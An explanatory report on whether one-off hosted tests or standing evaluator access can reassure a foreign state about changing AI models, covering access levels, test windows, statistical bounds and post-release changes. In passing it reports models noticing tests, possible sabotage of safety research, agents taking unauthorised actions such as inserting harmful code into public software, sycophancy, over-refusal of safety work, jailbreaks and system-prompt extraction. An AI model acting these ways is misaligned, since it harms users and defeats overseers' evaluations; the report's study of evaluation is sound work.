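# One-off hosted tests and standing evaluator access: which can reassure a foreign state about AI models that keep changing?

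## What are one-off tests and standing access?

One-off tests and standing access are two ways for outsiders to examine an advanced AI model without the developer handing it over. In a one-off test, evaluators examine one version of the model for a fixed period, called the test window, and have no right to return. The window usually falls before release and lasts days or weeks. Standing access gives evaluators a lasting right to examine successive versions, over a network connection or on the developer's premises. A state worried about models built in another country could use either arrangement. This report calls that state the visiting state, whether it sends its own evaluators or chooses others it trusts, and calls the developer and the state where it works the host.

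### Why the model stays with the host

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers set during training and stored in a file. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge, train it further, and remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A rival government would probably value a copy more than any test report, and the developer could never get the copy back.

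Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is a checkpoint. The main training run, on a large amount of text and other data, produces a general-purpose model. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills, for example with answers to imitate, ratings and practice on set tasks. Developers can repeat post-training after release, so one product name may cover several checkpoints in a year. They can also change the instructions, tools and filters around a model without changing its weights.

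In a hosted test, evaluators send the model questions and tasks through an application programming interface (API), a connection that carries requests in and answers out, or they work at machines on the host's site. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that both routes can support quite deep examination while the weights remain on the developer's servers. This arrangement does not fully protect the model. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can sometimes work out its size and architecture, and fuller data on its internal workings may allow someone to reconstruct parts of the weights. Developers accept some of this risk because outside evaluators bring methods that their own staff lack, and because governments and customers have more reason to believe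 an outsider's findings than a company's account of its own product.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can download that version and test it at home. Hosting matters for models whose weights stay secret, including those the public never sees.

### Four features that define an arrangement

| Feature | One-off test | Standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Versions covered | One checkpoint, usually a candidate for release | Successive checkpoints, before and after release |
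| Duration | A test window of days or weeks | Open-ended, or a long term that the parties can renew |
| Depth | As agreed: queries only, model internals, or staff and records | As agreed, across the same range |
| Who decides when testing happens | The host, in practice through its release schedule | The visiting state, a fixed calendar, or an agreed event |

The first row doesn't show a problem with internal use. Developers often start using a model themselves before release, and sometimes they use one that is never released. A test tied to release comes too late for the early use and misses unreleased models entirely. Standing access covers these models only if the agreement lists them. The version can also change during a test window. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change a good deal in the last weeks before release, so that users receive something rather different from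 what the evaluators examined.

They also recommend what they call stable access, meaning that evaluators can keep using the same model after newer ones have replaced it. This lets a second team repeat an earlier test and check the finding. Stable access differs from standing access because a state that could examine last year's checkpoint indefinitely would still learn nothing about this year's.

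The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less time. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Depth takes more explaining, because it has several parts. Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three grades:

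- With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the output, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. The host may also turn off its safety filters, or supply checkpoints from different points in training, or a "helpful-only" version that has had no training to refuse harmful requests.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, and lets evaluators train the model further on data of their own. Such training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.
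- White-box access opens the internals fully. Evaluators can read and alter the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and can design their own training objectives.

Separately, the host can disclose a little or a lot about each of the model's training data, the set-up in which it runs, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. For test results, for instance, the host could give anything from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports with transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, little more than a yes-or-no assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. Such an assurance has some use between a company and an evaluator with a working relationship, but a suspicious foreign government would be taking the host's word, which is what it hoped to avoid.

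Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three overall access levels. They suggest the lowest, black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models. The middle level, grey-box access with substantial information, is for releases with a significant jump in ability. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for step changes or cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. The scheme helps describe what a host has offered, but they wrote it with companies, regulators and independent evaluators in mind. Some of the safeguards it relies on, such as non-disclosure agreements, would do little to restrain a rival state.

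An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer with access like that of its staff, which is more than these levels describe. Some AI companies have allowed this. Embedded evaluators can ask engineers questions and read internal messages, and they may notice a training run that nobody had told them about.

Timing, the last row of the table, matters more than it seems to. If an agreement runs for ten years but the host chooses every test date, the visiting state has a series of one-off tests, each of which the host can prepare for. One remedy is a re-test trigger, an agreed event such as a new round of post-training that gives the evaluators the right to test again. The host then no longer decides when they can re-test, provided the evaluators can find out that the event has happened.

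### Long access can be shallow, and short access deep

The definitions don't specify how closely evaluators can examine a model, so a one-off test can be deep and standing access can be shallow. For example, an API account counts as standing access if it never expires and covers each new version on the day of its release. But if it permits only ordinary queries with all the safety filters on, it gives evaluators little more than any paying customer has. Charnock and colleagues note two weaknesses of testing a commercial product this way: the safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the rate of queries may leave evaluators with too few results for sound statistics.

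Suppose instead that evaluators run a one-off test for four weeks on the host's site, with white-box access, a helpful-only version of the model, the training records and interviews with the staff who built it. They would leave knowing far more about that checkpoint than the account holder ever will, but nothing first-hand about its successor. Deeper access improves the quality of a finding and longer access affects how long the visiting state can rely on it, so a negotiator who trades one for the other should know which the state lacks.

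Deep access can be partly wasted if it is brief, because evaluators may not have time to run fine-tuning experiments or build their own tests.

### Reassurance and verification

A visiting state may want either reassurance or verification from an examination. Reassurance lowers the state's suspicion. Verification would detect a breach of an agreement with a high enough probability that the host expects to be caught if it breaks the agreement. Verification requires a rule to check against, such as a limit on a model's capabilities, and some way of finding models that the host has not declared. Reassurance requires neither, and weaker evidence can provide it.

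A calculation with invented figures shows the gap. Suppose a government puts the chance that a foreign model could carry out a severe cyberattack at 40%. Its evaluators run a test that would reveal the ability, if the model has it, six times in ten, and that never raises a false alarm. They find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the ability is now

(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.16 / 0.76, or about 21%.

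The government's suspicion has roughly halved, which might well affect how it treats the host. But if the two states had signed a ban on such models, the same test would miss four violations in ten, and few governments would rely on such a test for their security.

The visiting state may ask what the model can do, for example whether it can break into well-defended computer systems or guide someone through making a pathogen. How far a negative answer can be trusted depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do. The state may also ask how the model behaves, including whether it keeps to its assigned task, deceives its users, or refuses dangerous requests. A model can have an ability and seldom use it, so good behaviour in a test does not show that the ability is absent.

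The third question, perhaps the hardest for a foreign state, is whether the version tested is the one in use. Suppose, in the earlier example, there is an even chance that a host with a dangerous model would present a harmless one instead. The test would then catch the dangerous model only three times in ten, and a clean result would lower the government's suspicion from 40% to about 32%. More skilful questioning would not help much, because the evaluators would be questioning the wrong model. They need other evidence, from records, people on the site or the hardware. The question also covers the system around the model. Charnock and colleagues observe that the software a model relies on to use tools and work through a task can significantly alter its performance even when the model is unchanged.

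### The US-China talks of 2026

Allies already test each other's models to some extent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the evaluators that had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model. Testing each other's models reached the diplomatic agenda between rivals only in the autumn of 2026.

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their economic and trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, according to the ministry (华尔街见闻, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, 2026), so it is run by officials whose main business is tariffs and investment. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and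 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel carries news of trouble that has already begun, but does not give either government a view of the other's models.

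In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking about the following week's meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, which he said would advance the dialogue.

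Judging by the public accounts, the understanding on AI reached in Shenzhen was about weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips that same week, and that Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing practices. The military understanding would also be a poor subject for a hosted test because it concerns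 how armed forces make decisions, and evaluators could examine a model for months without learning whether a commander had approved its use.

Even if the exchange Bessent expected takes place, it will fall well short of either arrangement. Officials can compare methods, thresholds and ways of eliciting a model's abilities while each country tests only its own models. This could be useful groundwork, because a visiting state will learn more from a result if it understands how the evaluators got it. But researchers' proposals for verification between the two countries go much further. Neither the September announcements nor the November accounts mention either country testing the other's models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

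## What can a test of days or weeks establish?

A short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear demonstration is enough. Showing that the model lacks the ability is much harder, and how close evaluators come depends on what they can do in the time available.

### From access to report

Before testing can start, the two sides must settle which checkpoint the evaluators will use, which safety filters will be off, and whether the evaluators can read the model's written reasoning. Anything they have not settled in advance takes up testing time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early checkpoints, some of the company's own results, and versions with fewer safeguards. Where necessary, OpenAI also agrees to keep no record of what the testers send. A government would probably insist on that term,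 because a host that learns the test questions can train the model on them.

Evaluators then run a few tasks and read the transcripts to check that their tests work, and they fix whatever is broken. In many tests, the model works as an agent, using tools such as a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. If a tool crashes or the connection limits the rate of requests, the model scores badly for reasons unrelated to its ability.

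Elicitation can take up whatever time is available. Evaluators vary the prompts, give the model more computing time, and build a scaffold, the software through which a model plans, uses tools and recovers from mistakes. A scaffold that suited the last model may hold back the new one. The final score is much stronger evidence of the model's limit if evaluators stopped because further effort no longer raised it than if they stopped because time ran out.

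Evaluators next repeat the runs, because a model's answers vary by chance. A single attempt at each task cannot distinguish a model that succeeds one time in ten from one that never does. They then go through the transcripts to see which failures were refusals, which were misunderstandings and which were real limits. Finally, they write the report, which the host often reviews. OpenAI's contracts require its written approval before testers publish, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of its 2026 tests. A visiting state might accept such terms for a public statement, but is unlikely to accept them for its own confidential report.

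When time is short, evaluators cut the middle of this sequence. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build custom scaffolds or re-run failed tests. They need this work to support a negative finding. Without it, they fall back on public benchmarks and basic prompting, which uncover obvious weaknesses. Setup, debugging and reporting still have to happen, so they take up a larger share of a short window.

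Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with visible reasoning. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and background knowledge of earlier models. It ran only a few tests of its own, to complement these. That may be a sensible use of ten days when the two organisations work together regularly, but a suspicious foreign government that did the same would be relying on the host for much of its evidence.

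A longer test would not have solved every problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not set the limit. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. METR also had too few hard tasks ready to run. Evaluators have to build such tasks before the test begins, perhaps months before.

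### How long evaluators have had

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and the tests it went through. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the test windows disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. The table below draws on that list up to April 2026 and on METR's summaries after that. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 as well, and used five tasks.

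| Model | Release | Evaluator | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
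| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The list is incomplete because many companies have not disclosed how long outside testers had. Miclchen compiled it with an AI model's help and checked only some entries, so individual figures may be wrong. Still, the testing windows listed for 2025 and 2026 generally ran from three days to three weeks.

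The EU's code of practice set its norm of 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, in July 2025. AEF-1, a standard from the same year that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, calls that period "often necessary" for substantially new systems. No entry from 2025 or 2026 shows that much testing. GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results about three weeks later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, four weeks after METR first had access.

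Release schedules are a more likely cause of the short windows than distrust of foreigners. Even the American government's own evaluators, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about a week to test each of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time. It received one early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, for a release on 5 February. According to a summary that Apollo helped to write for Anthropic's system card, preliminary testing found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it would learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. The summary says the testing should not be counted as evidence for or against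 the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

The UK AI Security Institute reported on the same model after only three working days. It was asking a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and had a set of tasks prepared for it. A very short test can be enough for a question that evaluators already know how to test. For other questions, an agreement should let evaluators return "no assessment" and should stop the host from presenting that as a pass.

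### Britain's tests of American models

The UK's AI Security Institute is the nearest existing example of a visiting state's evaluators, although Britain is a US ally. Britain set it up in 2023, and it studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American companies take part voluntarily (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

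For Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied a pre-release snapshot and let the institute choose what to test for. The institute simulated work inside an AI company and found no attempts by the model to undermine safety research. The model did refuse 26% of safety-research tasks, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. The institute acknowledged that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when it estimated a very low chance of being caught.

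Access of this kind is easy to lose. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British testers until American officials had examined them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the institute had been able to test the earlier Mythos 5, even though that model was also open only to selected American organisations. Nothing in the arrangement obliged Anthropic to do the same with Mythos 5.1.

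On 12 October the British government said that the institute would keep its early access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A rival state would have less goodwill to draw on than Britain had.

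### Testing a proxy

The final version of a model may not be ready until days before release. The UK institute has therefore considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version that is similar enough to the one the public will get. It has acknowledged that defining "similar enough" and validating the results are open scientific problems.

A proxy's result carries over to the released model only if training after the test has not changed the ability or behaviour in question. The tools, instructions and filters around the model must also be the same, or evaluators must know how any differences affect the result. The elicitation that worked best on the proxy must work about as well on the released model, or comparing their scores will mislead. A visiting state also needs evidence that the released model descends from the checkpoint it tested, by the route the host describes,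 which the British institute can largely take on trust.

A test that finds a dangerous capability stays informative for longer, as the model changes, than a test that finds none. If an early checkpoint can break into a well-defended network, the host already has a model that can do so, whatever happens to later versions. If the checkpoint cannot, a few more weeks of training might give it that ability.

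Evaluators can check whether an early snapshot matches the final model by repeating some tests on the final model. According to Anthropic's card, the UK institute later confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for both its main test snapshot and the released version. This tested the snapshot as a proxy for the release, but only for one model and a narrow set of behaviours. The gap between testing and release can also be longer than it was for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, when it had an early snapshot, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later. METR judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable results. A foreign government relying on that judgement in November would want to know what training took place between the snapshot and the release.

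### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose evaluators run n independent trials and see no failures, where a failure might be an act of sabotage or an answer to a forbidden question. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the evaluators cannot claim that on this evidence. If people used the model in the same way a million times a day, the clean record would be compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take three million clean trials.

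A week allows thousands of trials of short questions but far fewer of long agent tasks, where many of the worrying behaviours appear. Ticong writes that in cyber tests the UK institute reported in summer 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into public software that real people maintain. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. A smaller test could easily have missed the problem, since at a rate of 10 in 122, a team with time for only 20 runs would see no unauthorised actions about 18% of the time.

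The word "independent" also needs care. Evaluators might reach 3,000 trials by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If each scenario either provokes the failure or doesn't, the repeats add almost nothing, and the evidence amounts to 30 trials with a bound of about 10%. Intermediate cases have a standard correction from survey statistics, which replaces n with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as roughly 275, and the bound rises to about 1.1%. When no run fails, evaluators cannot estimate ρ from their own results and have to assume a value. They would usually do better to write more scenarios than to repeat the old ones, but writing scenarios is slow.

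All of this assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet in use. But someone trying to misuse a model searches for the rare request that works, then sends it repeatedly. The model may also behave better because it recognises a test, which is why Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that query-only tests no longer give strong evidence about deception. In either case, more trials only tighten the bound on the failure rate in testing, which may differ from the rate in use. Tests of ability have a similar problem, since a model that fails 3,000 times with poor prompting may still succeed with better prompting.

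The same arithmetic applies to checking a proxy. Suppose evaluators have run 3,000 trials without a failure on an early version and have time for 300 on the final one. If later training has raised the failure rate to 1 in 100, the 300 trials have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it has raised the rate to 1 in 1,000, the chance is 26%. A brief re-run can catch a large change, but it cannot by itself restore the bound that the longer test gave.

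### What short tests do well

None of these limits matters much when the test finds something. A working attack on a computer system is evidence that the model has the ability, even if the evaluators had only three days and poor tools, and the host can repeat the demonstration to check it. Short tests suit safeguards for the same reason. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute found a way round the safeguards in every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules, grew from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement in the defence. Several hours is still well within the shortest test period in the table.

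A host can also act on a problem found before release. The UK institute had told Anthropic that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused some legitimate requests for help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem and worked on it. In its own test, the refusal rate fell from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6, and the institute's tests also showed a large fall. Exchanges like this teach each side how the other works and which of its results to take seriously. Rival states have had almost no practice with such exchanges about AI models, and a single test on a narrow subject would be a reasonable start.

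A one-off test would also be comparatively easy to agree on, because the host need not decide what a foreign team may see next year. Charnock and colleagues note that short windows fit release deadlines and do not tie up the developer's staff for long. American companies have accepted such tests without any law requiring them to. Because a one-off test involves little commitment, the next one is easy to refuse, as Britain discovered with Mythos 5.1, but a government that has no access now loses nothing by that.

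### Risk before release

Even a good test may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model, however, can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights once they exist, and withdrawing the model from the public does not remove that risk. Employees may misuse the model in secret. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, during internal use or even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights elsewhere.

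METR considers testing before release probably necessary but insufficient. It asks developers to test earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast what their next models will be able to do. It also asks for tighter security, closer monitoring of internal use, and more openness about models that are not public.

Events since then have strengthened the argument about internal use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The models also converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. When METR evaluated Opus 5.5, one of its two main questions was whether AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's research while the model was in development.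 Evaluators can hardly answer that by questioning the finished model. They need information from inside the company.

The objection matters more to a foreign state than to a regulator protecting consumers, because a rival government most fears use by the host's armed forces or intelligence services, which requires no public release. The two states could instead tie the test to the start of internal use. The host would then have to declare when that use began, and the evaluators would be examining an earlier checkpoint that was still due for more training. Even a test on the first day of internal use would not prevent theft, which depends on how well the host guards the weights.

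## How do models change after they are tested?

A model that passes a test in March may give different answers in June, even if its name and weights have not changed. A foreign state that relies on an old result needs to know what the developer has changed, because each kind of change could invalidate different findings.

### Seven layers that can change

The entries on disclosure are a rough guide to developers' habits, and there are exceptions.

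| Layer | Typical change | Do developers tell outsiders? | Findings it could overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Another round of post-training | Yes for a new model name, often thinly for an update under the old one | Any, especially on refusals, honesty and sabotage |
| System instructions | A new line in the standing text that a model receives before each conversation | Seldom | Tone and refusals, sometimes skill |
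| Safety filters | Stricter or looser blocking of requests | In outline | Whether safeguards hold, and any ability measured through them |
| Routing | Some requests go to a different model | Sometimes, by a notice on the answer | Any, since another model may be answering |
| Tools and permissions | Internet access, memory, or new software for long tasks | Often, as a product feature | Ability on long tasks, and unauthorised actions |
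| Computing time per answer | A higher or lower default level of reasoning | Sometimes | Ability, and some behaviour |
| Numerical compression | Fewer digits in the weights or calculations, to save money | Rarely | Usually small differences in accuracy, occasionally odd failures |

Post-training can change a model most broadly because it can affect behaviour unrelated to what the developer meant to change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews several experiments that show this. In one, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions. In another, training on harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

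Developers constantly work on the items in the lower rows of the table, though these get less attention. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credits the low running costs of its summer models to "significant optimizations" at every major layer, including how the company runs the models to produce answers.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company rolled out a newly post-trained version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

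The update did well on OpenAI's own standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early explanation was that, in combination, they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. A visiting state would worry more about sabotage or help with weapons than about flattery, but combined post-training changes can shift those behaviours too, and testing each change separately would not reveal the shift.

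The faulty version was in use for about five days, so evaluators who tested the model once a month would probably have missed it. The public noticed quickly because ChatGPT had so many users (500 million a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). When only the developer's staff use a model, far fewer people can notice a change, and they all work for the host.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, all under the same name. It gave no advance notice of the one it later withdrew because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that it had put too little in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations. Outsiders tried to work out the changes themselves. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used a trick to extract the model's system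 instructions, and compared the text from before and after the withdrawal.

### Different answers from the same weights

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers although the company had not retrained them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread work between servers increased the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers also caused models to insert occasional Thai or Chinese words into English answers, or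 to make obvious errors in code.

The remaining fault was a mismatch in numerical precision. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, which sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. When engineers fixed this, they exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which in some configurations returned completely wrong results. The same question could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

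Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users' complaints led the company to investigate. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, announced that the company had found the causes. Anthropic published the full account on 17 September.

The faults show how much a test result can depend on how evaluators reach the model, though nothing in that account suggests that they made Claude dangerous. On Google's cloud service, the routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a team testing Sonnet 4 there would almost certainly have missed it. Once the fault affected a conversation, it also tended to persist, so a team could have had one bad conversation among many normal ones and attributed it to chance.

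A similar episode followed in 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, describes three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. A message in the product explained this. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
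- On 26 March it began clearing the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the clearing then continued at every turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added system instructions that limited the text between uses of tools to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later included one on which scores fell by 3%, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

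None of the three affected the API, which is how outside evaluators usually reach a model. A team with API access could have tested Claude every day that spring and missed all of them.

The software around a model can also raise its performance, which is more worrying for a state relying on a finding that the model lacks some ability. In July 2026 OpenAI changed two settings in the software through which GPT-5.6 Sol attempted ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The changes let the model keep its earlier reasoning and made the software condense old material when space ran short. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows the model solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. Evaluators who had used the official software and reported a low limit on the model's ability would have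 been wrong once anyone changed those settings.

Computing time can affect behaviour as well as skill. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused these shifts deliberately in small models, so the experiment does not show how often commercial updates cause similar ones. Still, a visiting state has reason to test with reasoning both on and off, and to treat a result at one setting as unproven at the other.

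### One model, two names and several sets of filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies received Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted. When Fable's filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's tests, the filters stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had stronger cyber abilities than any other model in the world. A visiting state that tested Fable through an ordinary account would have learned mostly about the filters, with almost no evidence of what the underlying model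 could do.

Another safeguard took effect without notifying the user. If Fable detected a request to help develop advanced AI models, it still answered, but less well. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card on the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and had disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Researchers objected within hours, and by the next day the company had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Before then, evaluators who had not read that paragraph and were testing whether Fable could speed up AI research might have mistaken the weaker answers for the limit of the model's ability.

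A US government directive led Anthropic to suspend access to both models on 12 June. Fable 5 returned with stricter filters, and AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that it scored about 10 points lower than in June on one benchmark. This is a single figure from a minor source, but one would expect a drop if an older model was now answering more of the questions.

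### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of a changing model, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions through its API, so the researchers could ask each the same questions. They used eight kinds of task, left the system instructions at their default, and reduced the randomness of the answers. The table gives some of their results.

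| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Correct count of "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered them under a known jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
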